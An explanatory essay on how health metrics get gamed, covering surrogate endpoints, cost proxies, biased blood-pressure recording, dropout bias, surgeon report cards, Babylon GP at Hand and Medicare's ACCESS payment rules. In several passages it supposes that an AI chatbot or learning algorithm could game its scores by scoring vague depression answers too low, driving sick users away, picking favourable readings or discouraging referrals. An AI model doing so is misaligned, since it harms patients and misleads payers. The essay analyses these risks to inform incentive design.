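In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A treatment's effect on health has two parts:

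change in health = benefit from the change in the proxy + all other effects of the treatment.

A score based on a proxy such as blood sugar leaves out a treatment's other effects on health. People with lower blood sugar tend to be healthier, partly because many of them have mild diabetes or none. A doctor who uses several drugs to force a patient's blood sugar down lowers the number without making the disease milder, and adds the drugs' side effects. An algorithm that picks whichever treatment lowers the number most will tend to pick aggressive treatments, whose other effects may also be large.

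Goodhart's law is a tendency, however, and a target can be met without a rise in deaths, as in ADVANCE. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's results from patients with a recent heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. How well a surrogate works depends on the treatment and the patients, so a developer who changes either needs new evidence.

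### Predicting cost in place of illness

Some proxies are misleading even before anyone optimises for them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients with complex health needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated a high cost as a sign of serious illness.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the audit, which used data from 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores and too often passed them over. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. According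 to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. They cautioned that their findings came from one algorithm at one centre.

The mistake was to treat people's use of care as their need for it. A conventional test of validity would not have caught this because, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out, cost is a reliable, well-measured record of how much care people use.

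The same mistake could make a health-advice system look better than it is. Suppose an insurer rewards a system for lowering its users' medical costs. Costs fall when people get healthier, but they also fall when people give up on seeing a doctor. The system could then score well among users who have trouble getting care, even if their health is getting worse.

### Who takes the measurement

The blood sugar results in ACCORD and the costs in Obermeyer's data were real, but a recorded number can also be wrong. Errors are more likely to make a result look better than it is when the person or company that benefits from a good result does the measuring.

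Users can get a better number by taking several genuine readings and submitting only the best one. With the figures used earlier, one person's blood pressure readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of about 8 mmHg. If users take readings on two days and submit the lower one, the recorded pressure will be nearly 5 mmHg too low on average. If they submit the lowest of three, it will be about 7 mmHg too low.

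Blood pressure readings also tend to fall within a single session. In *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification*, a study of survey data from Bangladesh, the average of the second and third systolic readings was 1.2 mmHg below the first. A service that used the first reading at entry but the average of the second and third at follow-up would report a small improvement in people whose health had not changed.

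Thresholds can also allow a measured outcome to improve when health does not. In *Identifying Threshold Bias in Recorded Blood Pressure*, Foti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the term *threshold bias* for recording readings just below a blood pressure goal, intentionally or not. They suggest it may arise from incentives to improve blood pressure control or from a wish to avoid changing a patient's medication.

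The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), introduced in 2004, bases part of family doctors' pay on meeting targets, including some for blood pressure. These targets were associated with a preference for recording readings that ended in the even digit just below the target. The odds of such a systolic reading were about 1.5 times as high in patients with diabetes, and about 1.7 times as high in those with chronic kidney disease. Patients also favour readings just below a threshold, even when no money is involved. In south-east Scotland, people with hypertension texted their home readings to a system that sent an alert at 135. Their most common reading was 134, which made up 3.7% of the total, compared with 2.8% among patients whose monitors transmitted readings automatically.

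These shifts are small, and the Scottish one probably made little difference to anyone's care. But they have a larger effect on a score that counts how many patients meet a target. If 5% of patients have a reading of 136 and someone writes down 134 instead, the average falls by only 0.1 mmHg, while the share below 135 rises by 5 percentage points.

Digital devices don't necessarily prevent biased recording of blood pressure. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* analysed readings from 51,875 pregnant women in five low- and middle-income countries. Repeating and averaging the readings reduced the preference for particular final digits but did not correct the tendency to avoid values at clinical thresholds.

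### Questionnaires given by a chatbot

An examiner can influence the result more in a conversation than with a blood pressure cuff. The PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for measuring depression, has nine items scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Some chatbots now ask the questions themselves, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* lists two academic prototypes that use the PHQ-9 or a shorter version this way.

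One of them, HopeBot, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Guo, Lai and colleagues tested it on 132 adults in the UK and China (*Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, 2026). Participants filled in the PHQ-9 alone and then answered HopeBot's questions in the same session. The language model matched each spoken or typed answer to one of the four options, asking for clarification if the answer was vague, and conventional software added up the scores. The two totals differed by a median of 1 point, and HopeBot's were not systematically higher or lower, but they put 28% of participants in a neighbouring severity category.

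*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* tested ChatGPT on rating depression from transcripts of interviews with standardised patients. ChatGPT's total scores agreed very well with those of human experts, but it was less accurate on individual symptoms, often overrated insomnia and sometimes added up the total incorrectly.

HopeBot had not been treating its participants, and no one's fee depended on their scores. Its results are good evidence that a chatbot can be a fairly neutral examiner under those conditions. But someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks about their low mood may want to please it, or may answer more cheerfully just after a comforting conversation.

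A developer who selects chatbots by their users' questionnaire totals could also end up with one that scores vague answers too low. If a user says "sometimes", the chatbot might record "several days" (1 point) when "more than half the days" (2 points) would be more accurate. Doing this on three questions lowers a total of 12 to 9, just below the usual screening threshold of 10. The chatbot would have many opportunities to do this, because a third of HopeBot's participants asked for help interpreting the questions or the scoring.

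Researchers could find out how much this matters by randomly assigning users of an advice chatbot to answer questions either from the chatbot or on a separate form. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, reviewed 18 studies, none of which made this comparison. The review might have missed one that did, because it excluded studies purely about therapy. The closest study it includes followed 34 users of a chatbot called Vickybot for a month, without a control group. Recent research has therefore tested chatbots mainly as assessment tools, and there is little evidence about chatbots that both assess and advise their users.

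### Independent measurement and hard endpoints

Measurement by someone with no stake in the result can remove much of this favourable bias, and the correction can be large. *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China* compared an automated system with conventional blood pressure recording. Average systolic pressure was 12.3 mmHg higher under the automated system, and the share of patients whose hypertension counted as controlled fell from 90.2% to 42.0%. In other settings, automated readings were lower than routine ones, by about 10 mmHg in one quality improvement project. A company could therefore shift its result by about 10 mmHg in either direction by changing its method between the first and last readings, so an independent examiner also has to use the same method throughout.

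Independent measurement doesn't correct for regression to the mean, because an unbiased second reading also regresses. It also doesn't make a proxy more relevant to health. An independent laboratory would have confirmed that ACCORD's intensive treatment had lowered blood sugar.

Hard endpoints, such as death or hospital admission, address the problem with proxies. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* cites trials of heart rhythm drugs, including CAST, as examples of what researchers can learn from hard endpoints. Death is difficult to misrecord, although the certificate may give the wrong cause. Admission is a weaker endpoint because it depends on whether people have access to care and decide to seek it. An app could reduce admissions by persuading people with chest pain to stay at home.

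The main disadvantage of hard endpoints is that they are rare. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a rough rule is

people needed in each group = 16 × variance ÷ (difference between the groups)².

By the rule, a trial needs 16 × 225 ÷ 4 = 900 people in each group to detect a 2 mmHg difference in blood pressure when the standard deviation is 15. Now suppose the outcome is death. About 4% of the standard group died in ACCORD, and good advice might reduce that risk by a tenth, to 3.6%. Detecting that difference would take about 36,000 people in each group, followed for three and a half years. A popular app may have that many users, but they are probably healthier than ACCORD's patients, so fewer would die and the trial would have to be larger still. CAST could stop after 10 months with about 1,500 patients only because the drugs it tested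 were so dangerous.

The delay is an even bigger problem for a system that keeps learning while in use. The HeartSteps algorithm receives its reward half an hour after each suggestion. An algorithm rewarded for survival would have to wait years, and its developers would probably have replaced it by then. In practice, developers will train on proxies and can use deaths and admissions only as an occasional check.

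Even then they need a good comparison. In *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality*, Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016) studied whether the QOF had reduced deaths from the diseases it targeted. The care it paid for had improved faster than before in the first three years. When the researchers compared the UK with 27 other high-income countries, the programme seemed to have prevented 12.8 deaths a year per 100,000 people. But death rates in those countries had already been following a different trend from the UK's, so the researchers built a "synthetic UK", a weighted mix of countries whose death rates had closely matched the UK's before 2004. The estimate shrank to 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 when they used this comparison. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more, so seven years of national death records were not enough to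 establish whether the programme had saved any lives.

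## Can the average improve because the sickest users leave?

Even a neutral examiner with a perfectly accurate cuff can measure only the users who turn up. In the hypothetical blood pressure service, 300 of the 1,000 users had quit by the six-month reading. Their absence lowered the reported average by 2 mmHg, a drop that required no change in anyone's blood pressure.

### How much the leavers matter

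Write S = 1 for a user who stays long enough for the service to measure her and S = 0 for one who leaves. Y is the reading she gives, or would have given, and p is the share of users who stay. The covariance of S and Y is the mean of S × Y minus the product of their separate means. Leavers contribute zero to S × Y, so its mean is p times the average among those who stay. It follows that

mean among those who stay − mean among all = Cov(S, Y) ÷ p.

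In the example, the covariance is 0.7 × 138 − 0.7 × 140 = −1.4, and −1.4 ÷ 0.7 = −2.

The covariance is negative when people with high readings tend to leave. It is zero if users leave for reasons unrelated to their blood pressure, and the service could then lose nine users in ten without biasing its average. It is positive if healthy users leave because they no longer feel they need help, which makes the average look worse than it should.

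A weak tendency for users with higher blood pressure to leave is enough to lower the average noticeably. If readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg and 70% of users stay, a correlation of −0.2 between staying and blood pressure lowers the average by about 2 mmHg. If only 10% stay, the same correlation lowers it by 9 mmHg.

Comparing the remaining users with their own starting readings removes some of this bias. Suppose half the thousand had milder hypertension and half more severe, and the service would have recorded a fall of 10 in both halves.

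| | Milder | More severe | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Mean at entry | 143 | 157 | 150 |
| Stayed six months | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Recorded mean if all had stayed | 133 | 147 | 140 |
| Recorded mean of those who stayed | 133 | 147 | 138 |

The 700 who stayed averaged 148 at entry, so their average fell by 10, the same as for the whole thousand. But this correction fails if people leave because the advice isn't working for them. If the 250 leavers with severe hypertension would have recorded 151 instead of 147, the average fall for the whole thousand would have been 9, and the service would still report 10.

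### Who leaves digital programmes

Losing 30% of participants is ordinary. The scoping review *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Young People Aged 16-25 Years* found that an average of 66% of participants finished, with a range from 16% to 100% across studies. Retention can be much lower for apps that people download on their own. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight US studies in which 109,914 people used an app to track conditions such as asthma, depression and heart disease. The median participant stayed for 5.5 days.

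The sickest people were not the first to leave those studies. Participants who had the condition under study stayed for a median of 13 days, compared with 6 for those who didn't, and people over 60 stayed longer than the young. However, everyone in a hypertension service has hypertension, so the relevant comparison there is between severe and mild cases. *Digital health interventions for all?* lists poorer initial health as a predictor of dropout, along with less education and low confidence in one's ability to make the change the programme asks for.

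In *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, Zhang, Pratap and colleagues (2023) followed 614 people with a history of depression for up to two years. The least engaged group started about 4 points higher on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. But once the researchers adjusted for age, study site, phone brand and other characteristics, the starting score no longer predicted when people stopped taking part.

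The adjusted result helps explain why people leave, but it can't rule out that dropout improved the average, because the identity uses the raw covariance. If people with unreliable phones drop out early and are also more depressed, the average score of those who remain improves, even if depression played no part in their leaving.

Most of the apps in these two papers only collected data, so the papers provide little evidence about how many people leave because of the advice they get.

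### How advice can drive people away

Some advice is more than a user can manage, such as walking 10,000 steps a day with bad knees. A coach that reports every missed target will discourage the people who miss the most. A service can also keep referring a user elsewhere, or make her get through a chatbot before she can speak to a nurse. All of these are hardest on users who are doing badly, so a developer who picks the app version with the best average may pick one that drives those users away. An algorithm could also learn to drive them away.

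Referral is the hardest case to judge. An app should tell a user with a reading of 190 and a severe headache to get medical help at once. If a hospital clinic then takes over her care, the app's average improves. A company that wanted to get rid of an expensive user could have its app send her the same message. In both cases, the company's records would show a high reading, a referral and a departure.

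Babylon GP at Hand shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. In 2017, this National Health Service (NHS) practice in London began offering an app with a symptom checker and video or telephone appointments. Patients had to leave their old practice to join. According to NHS England's *GP at Hand* fact sheet, the practice's website at first told people with certain complex needs to seek advice before registering. After a review in September 2018, the practice agreed to remove its list of conditions for which registration might not be clinically appropriate. It still advised some patients, including some who were frail or pregnant, that remote care might not suit them. Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues (2020) report in *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* that the practice also encouraged people who needed frequent face-to-face appointments to register elsewhere.

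This may have been good advice, since a doctor on a screen can't examine an abdomen. It also suited the practice financially, because the NHS paid practices a fixed sum per patient, adjusted for age, sex and the health needs of the area, but not effectively for each patient's own illnesses. About 94% of the practice's patients were under 45, and 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% in an average English practice. Pulse Today quotes the independent evaluation by Salisbury and colleagues as finding that Babylon was "not incurring" some of the costs of treating complex patients.

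The evaluators were reluctant to call this cream-skimming. Babylon's patients had fewer long-term conditions than others of their age and sex, but they consulted a doctor about 4.3 times a year, more than the national average for their age. Salisbury and colleagues argue that the NHS payment formula was more at fault than Babylon's model.

Many patients also left. Postelnicu reports in *Third-party evaluation of Babylon GP at Hand looks at its impact* that 28% had deregistered since July 2017, compared with a London average of about one in six. Their reasons included poor care, having to book a video or telephone consultation before seeing a doctor in person, and a change in their health needs. The last is what we would expect if people left when they became ill. The Health Foundation, a UK charity, pointed out that 51% of survey respondents who had left or intended to leave said they were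 unhappy with the quality of care. But only about 6% of patients answered the survey, and the evaluators had no data on health outcomes. They could not explain why so many people left so soon after joining, and nobody knows whether those who left were sicker than those who stayed.

That gap affects the most favourable evidence for the practice, *The Effect of 24/7, Digital-First, NHS Primary Care on Acute Hospital Spending*, by Winward, Patel and colleagues, who all worked for Babylon. They found that the NHS spent less on hospital care for Babylon's patients than for others in north-west London, after adjusting for need. Because people who joined had already been using less hospital care, the team raised Babylon's costs by 12% to compensate, but they made no similar correction for people who left. They attributed spending to the practice where a patient was registered, so if someone fell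 ill and returned to her old practice, her later hospital costs counted towards that practice's spending instead of Babylon's.

A patient can also stay on the list while other services provide the more difficult care. Babylon's patients had to ring NHS 111, the national helpline, if they needed urgent help and couldn't get to a clinic. *Lessons from the Babylon Health saga* (Oliver, 2019) notes that they used NHS 111 and urgent care more than other patients did, despite being younger and having fewer health problems.

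### When surgeons choose their patients

Surgeons' report cards provide better evidence of selection, because researchers could also follow patients who never had the operation. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The state added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania published its first report card. Early studies found that deaths after surgery in New York fell substantially.

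Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, asked whether the surgeons had begun to operate on healthier people. Using Medicare claims for elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, they compared changes in the two states with those in the rest of the country. They looked at everyone who had bypass surgery and, separately, at everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Surgeons can decline risky bypass patients because most of these operations are elective, but hospitals have little choice about which heart attack patients to admit.

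Among bypass patients, the report cards were associated with a fall of about 1 percentage point in deaths within a year, much as the earlier studies had found. But these patients were also healthier before surgery. Their hospital use in the preceding year, which the researchers used as a measure of illness, fell by roughly 4% to 5% relative to other states. Among heart attack patients, prior hospital use did not fall, and deaths within a year rose by about 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

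Surgeons did more bypass operations after the report cards appeared, but all the extra operations went to patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients got no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon. They also did worse, as their readmissions for heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points more than those of healthier patients. The overall readmission rate for heart failure was 9.4%. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

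Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. Their data covered at most the first four years, too short for poor surgeons to retire or for others to improve much. The study also assumes that nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. When the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant, though the harm to sicker patients remained.

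Some of the sorting may have helped. Teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat more severely ill heart attack patients, which would be good if those hospitals were better at difficult cases. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post, presents later work by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that publication leads to both better care and selection. If that is right, a state can't easily get one without the other.

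Researchers have since had a similar debate about accountable care organisations (ACOs), groups of US doctors and hospitals that keep part of the savings when their Medicare patients cost less than expected. Markovitz and colleagues concluded that the savings were illusory, partly because ACOs were "pruning" doctors who had costly patients. McWilliams, Zaslavsky and colleagues, in *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, replied that earlier studies had found little change in ACOs' patients relative to local comparison groups. McWilliams and Hatfield found no evidence that ACOs had manipulated their membership. They also showed that the departure of high-risk patients is misleading evidence without knowing how many leave practices outside the programme.

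Similarly, if a fifth of a health app's sickest users leave in a year, that doesn't prove the app drove them away, because a fifth might have left any service.

### Putting the leavers back

The standard fix is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who left. For the invented service, that means reporting on all thousand people who joined. Dranove and colleagues similarly suggest reporting hospital deaths among all patients with an illness, instead of only those who had an operation. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that the number or mix of surgery patients changed there. But they also doubted that report cards built on such basic data had influenced anyone.

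Intention-to-treat analysis determines whom to count, though this takes some care when patients and doctors join or leave. MedPAC, which advises the US Congress on Medicare, tried several definitions of an ACO's patients when it estimated the programme's savings. Intention-to-treat doesn't provide missing readings, so someone still has to estimate or collect them.

One way to fill in the missing results is to count every leaver as a failure. If 1,000 users started and 420 of the 700 who remain meet their target, the service reports 42% instead of 60%. For an average, the equivalent is to assume that leavers stayed at their entry readings. In the example with milder and more severe hypertension, this gives a fall of 7 instead of the 10 that a full set of readings would have shown. The assumption is cautious but not always the worst case, because some leavers may have got worse. It also counts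 a user who recovered and deleted the app the same as one who had a stroke.

Weighting makes less drastic assumptions. Half the users with severe hypertension stayed, so each of them counts as two people, and each of the milder users who stayed counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. The weighted mean is 140, which is what the service would have recorded if everyone had stayed. But this works only if the people who stayed in each group resemble those who left it. If the users with severe hypertension who left would have recorded 151, the true mean is 141, but weighting still gives 140. Weighting also becomes unreliable when few people stay. If 5% of a group remain, each person counts as 20, and one odd reading can shift the result.

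Pratap and colleagues suggest that trials could begin with an initial period of a week or two and exclude anyone who has stopped using the app by the end of it. This gives a trial more power to detect an effect among committed users, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make those users representative. A company that reported only on people who had completed a first month would discard most of the evidence about which users it drives away.

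It is better to trace the users who leave. Death registers and insurance claims cover people who have deleted an app, and some users who leave keep sending data passively. In the depression study, 45% of the group that answered the fewest surveys kept sharing Fitbit data for an average of 42 weeks. However, a Fitbit records sleep and heart rate and can't replace a depression questionnaire. Users who leave may also withdraw their consent, which evaluators have to respect.

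A service can trace a random sample of the people who leave instead of all of them. If the blood pressure service picked 60 of its 300 leavers at random and sent a nurse to measure all 60, it would know the average for the full thousand users to within about 1 mmHg. The leavers' own average would be uncertain by nearly 4 mmHg, but they make up only 30% of the total. Getting all 60 to agree would be difficult, and those who refuse may again be the sickest.

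### What risk adjustment misses

Risk adjustment is meant to remove the motive for selection. A payer uses characteristics such as age and diagnosis to predict each patient's outcome, and judges the provider against that prediction. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons this may not work. Surgeons know things about a patient that aren't in the database, so they can pick people who are healthier than their records suggest. A poor surgeon does nearly as well as a good one on easy cases, and so can hide the difference by taking them. Even a fair adjustment is imprecise, so a surgeon who fears being ranked at the bottom has reason to avoid patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

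An AI system with access to months of messages and readings could have a similar advantage over the payer. A user who writes that she has stopped filling her prescriptions is likely to have poor outcomes, but the payer can't tell that from her age and diagnosis.

The choice of formula can also change the result by more than the effect being measured. Winward and colleagues adjusted for need in three ways, each based on an NHS funding formula. In 2018–19, hospital spending on Babylon's patients was 12%, 31% or 54% below the regional average, depending on the method. According to Hammersmith and Fulham CCG's *Babylon GP at Hand update* (2020), NHS England later decided to adjust local health budgets for the age, gender and previous practice of patients who joined digital practices. A patient's previous practice gives some information about the neighbourhood, but doesn't show whether she was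 one of the practice's sicker patients.

### When keeping a user is the harm

Any payer that rewards results, including Medicare in its ACCESS programme, needs a rule for people who leave, but a strict rule can also harm users. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of meeting her blood pressure target if she stays with the app, but would be much safer at a hospital clinic. If the score counts only those who stay, and 60% of them meet their targets, her departure raises the score. If everyone who leaves counts as a failure, the app does better by keeping her, since she might still meet her target. An app that told her the readings were nothing to worry about would then outscore one that sent her to the clinic.

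If a score leaves out users who quit, a company can raise it by losing anyone whose chance of a good outcome is below its average. Counting everyone who quits as a failure instead rewards the company for keeping any user who has some chance of a good outcome. Neither incentive depends on whether the user would be better off staying or leaving.

A payer could exempt medically justified referrals from the penalty, but the company would then have a reason to find a medical justification for referring every user it wants to lose. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of referrals, along with what each user had told the app. They would catch the most obvious abuses but find borderline referrals harder to judge. They would also miss users who left because the app was tiresome, since those users were never referred.

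The payer could instead measure everyone a fixed time after joining, including those who have left, and count the results towards the app's score. Sending the woman to the clinic would then raise the score if the clinic helped her, and dropping her with no other care would lower it if she got worse. This comes closest to rewarding the right decision, but it makes the company answerable for care it doesn't provide. A company that expected to be blamed for a bad local hospital might avoid enrolling that hospital's patients, and counting leavers wouldn't reveal this because those patients would never have joined.

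## What happens when payment depends on patients' measured results?

Medicare's ACCESS programme, which began in July 2026, faces all of these problems. It pays organisations according to their patients' results, so CMS has had to decide who takes the readings, when they are taken, and which patients count.

CMS pays organisations, each of which must appoint a physician as medical director, but some of them deliver care largely through software. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes services in which clinicians use AI and remote monitoring, and others in which an application treats the patient directly while a clinician oversees it. One example is a virtual programme for muscle and joint pain that combines AI-guided exercise with a wearable monitor and is supervised by a physical therapist.

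It is hard to tell which organisations in ACCESS use AI to advise patients. CMS asks about AI-enabled devices on the application form, but its planned public directory would show only each organisation's tracks, conditions and results. A patient could choose a service from that directory without learning how much of its advice comes from software.

### The fee and the targets

Patients enrol for 12 months in one of four tracks: early heart, kidney and metabolic problems (including high blood pressure); more advanced disease of the same kinds; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the first-year fee for the early track at $360 per patient. Medicare pays 80% of that, or $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it. CMS pays half of Medicare's share over six months, at $24 a month, then withholds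 the other half until it knows the results.

Each target depends on the patient's starting measurement. For blood pressure, the rules in force until the end of 2027 require systolic pressure to fall by 15 mmHg or to end below 130. A patient who starts at 152 has to reach 137 (CMS, *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar*, 2026), while one who starts at 140 has to get below 130. Earlier CMS documents gave a fall of 10 mmHg as an example.

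Regression to the mean is less likely to produce the larger fall. In the earlier example of people who start at 155, about 35% would have a second reading at least 10 lower without treatment, but only about 20% would have one at least 15 lower. CMS also requires each submitted value to be an average of three or more readings, which should reduce the effect further.

A patient counts as a success only if she meets every target that applies to her. In the early track, everyone has targets for blood pressure and weight, and some also have targets for cholesterol or blood sugar. A patient whose blood pressure falls by 30 but whose cholesterol stays above her target doesn't count as a success. If a patient had an 80% chance of meeting each of four targets, and the chances were independent, she would have a 41% chance of meeting them all.

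CMS then divides the number of successes by the number of patients it counts. An organisation gets the full fee if at least 50% succeed. Below that, its share of the fee is the success rate divided by 50%, although the cut can't exceed half. For 100 patients in the early track, Medicare's payments work out as follows:

| Patients who meet all their targets | Share of the full fee | Medicare pays |
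|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $14,400 |
| 25 | 50% | $14,400 |
| 40 | 80% | $23,040 |
| 50 | 100% | $28,800 |
| 80 | 100% | $28,800 |

Between 25 and 50 successes, each extra one earns the organisation $576, twice what Medicare pays for a patient's whole year, but the fifty-first earns nothing. An organisation that expects to finish just under 50% therefore has a strong financial incentive to concentrate on patients who are very close to success, and little to spend time on those who have missed a target and can no longer meet it.

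An organisation with very few successes still gets a minimum of $144 per patient, and CMS notes that each additional activity in technology-supported care generally costs little. Software that did almost nothing could be profitable at that price if it enrolled enough people. However, CMS can expel organisations with poor results, and it has said it will raise the minimum success rate with each year of participation. For now the rate is 50% for everyone, including organisations in their first year.

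Fixed targets give organisations less reason to treat patients too aggressively than rewarding the largest possible change would. In ACCESS, a patient with diabetes meets the blood sugar target if her HbA1c ends below 7.5% or falls by a percentage point, and the organisation earns nothing extra for lowering it further. In the ACCORD trial, more patients died in the intensive group, which aimed for less than 6%, than in the standard group.

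The targets for depression are less sensible for patients whose starting scores are very high or borderline. Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more needs to improve by 5 points. A patient who goes from 25 to 20 therefore meets the target while still severely depressed, and one who goes from 10 to 6 misses it despite ending well below the usual screening threshold.

### Which leavers count?

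Suppose 100 patients enrol and 40 meet all their targets. The organisation gets 80% of the full fee. If 20 of the other 60 left early and CMS left them out of the count, the success rate would be 40 out of 80, and the organisation would get the full fee without helping any more patients.

CMS rules now mostly prevent this. Patients who choose to leave or lose contact with the organisation stay in the denominator and count as failures. The calculation excludes patients who become ineligible or move out of the area where the organisation is licensed.

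| What happens to 20 of the 60 patients who miss their targets | Success rate | Share of the full fee |
|---|---|---|
| They stay for the whole year | 40 of 100 | 80% |
| They quit or lose contact | 40 of 100 | 80% |
| Half quit and half become ineligible | 40 of 90 | 89% |
| They all move away or become ineligible | 40 of 80 | 100% |

In the last row, losing 20 patients does not in itself increase the organisation's fees. The full fee for 80 patients is 80 × $288 = $23,040, the same as 80% of the fee for 100. The organisation gains only if it keeps the monthly payments it received for the 20 patients before they left, which could total $2,880, or if it saves money by no longer treating them.

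Counting people who quit as failures gives organisations a good reason to keep patients engaged. If a third of patients quit, three-quarters of the rest must meet all their targets for the organisation to reach the 50% threshold. CMS says it set the threshold at that level partly to allow for some disengagement.

The exemption for ineligible patients is more worrying, because some patients become ineligible by getting much sicker. The exclusions include severe heart failure and stage 4 kidney disease in the heart and kidney tracks, and suicidal thoughts in the depression track. Suppose 5 of 100 patients with depression become suicidal during the year and 48 of the other 95 meet their targets. With those five excluded, the success rate is 50.5%, so the organisation gets the full fee. If they had counted as failures, the rate would have been 48%. Patients who die are presumably excluded too,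 since CMS automatically removes anyone no longer in Medicare.

This exemption is sensible, because a suicidal patient needs more than an app, and an organisation shouldn't lose money by handing her over to someone who can help. But the success rate then doesn't show whether a service spotted a crisis early or helped to cause it. Detailed rules might narrow the exemption, and in March 2026 CMS promised a further paper on scoring and exclusions.

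### When to take the last reading

CMS has dealt with some of the measurement problems. Blood pressure readings must come from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits them with a time stamp, and nobody may type them in. That should prevent the kind of rounding that turned 136 into 134. Organisations also can't change the wording or order of the questions in a depression questionnaire, which seems to rule out a chatbot that asks them in its own words. Patients can still report their weight from their own bathroom scales.

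The timing is looser, because an organisation can submit its final blood pressure reading any time from 90 days before the end of the patient's year to 60 days after it. For depression and for muscle and joint pain, the period begins 180 days before the end of the year. If a patient meets her targets early and then gets worse, the result still counts as a success. CMS's original application document had called for final results even from patients who met their targets early, to make sure that the improvement lasted.

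This choice of dates can matter a great deal for a patient near a threshold. Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 132 and her submitted averages vary around that with a standard deviation of 5. Each submitted average then has about a 34% chance of being below 130. The 150-day period contains about ten fortnights, and if her readings in each were independent, she would almost certainly average below 130 in at least one. A company with a connected cuff in her home could wait for that fortnight and submit its average. CMS still collects readings after an early success and uses them for monitoring and audits, so it could notice if an organisation's patients tended to relapse soon after their results were submitted.

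### Advice about seeing someone else

The second payment test requires at least 90% of patients to go the whole year without receiving substitute services from another provider for the same condition. CMS lists the services it regards as substitutes for the care the organisation should provide. If fewer than 90% of patients meet this condition, CMS divides the actual percentage by 90% to get the share of the fee it pays, but the cut can't exceed 25%. If an organisation fails both payment tests, CMS applies only the larger cut.

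CMS reasonably wants to avoid paying one company to manage a patient's back pain and another to start over. But patients ask health advisers whether they need to see somebody else, and for listed services this test rewards an adviser for saying no.

Medicare pays $144 a year for each patient with muscle and joint pain, so an organisation that treats 100 of them receives $14,400. Ten of these patients can have an evaluation by an outside physical therapist at no cost to the organisation. If its results are otherwise good, the eleventh evaluation costs it $160, more than Medicare pays for that patient for the year. A chatbot that suggests two more weeks of exercises will score better than one that suggests a physical therapist. The exercises may be good advice for most people with back pain, but the chatbot that suggests them would score better even when they aren't.

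The original list for the depression track included a first session of individual psychotherapy. CMS has since removed psychotherapy but added a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation, so an app could lose money when a patient it has failed to help sees a psychiatrist for the first time. For high blood pressure, the list includes ambulatory monitoring, in which a patient wears a cuff that takes readings throughout the day. Doctors use it to check whether other readings are misleading, so the organisation has a small incentive to discourage an independent check on the number that determines its fee.

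The test counts only listed services, which don't include ordinary visits to a family doctor, emergency visits or hospital stays. If an app sends a patient to her doctor, who prescribes a second blood pressure drug, the app gets the credit for the lower reading. CMS also requires organisations to refer patients whose needs exceed what they can offer. Because only the larger cut applies, the second test doesn't affect every organisation. One with 40 successes out of 100 has already lost 20% of its fee, so it loses nothing more until at least 29 patients have received a listed service.

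### The dispute over hospital readmissions

Medicare has tied payment to lower use of care before, and researchers still disagree about whether patients died as a result. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, began penalising hospitals in October 2012 if too many of their patients returned within 30 days of discharge. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the maximum penalty later reached 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments for inpatient stays. A hospital can avoid readmissions by preparing patients better for going home, but also by being less willing to admit them when they come back, and a patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission.

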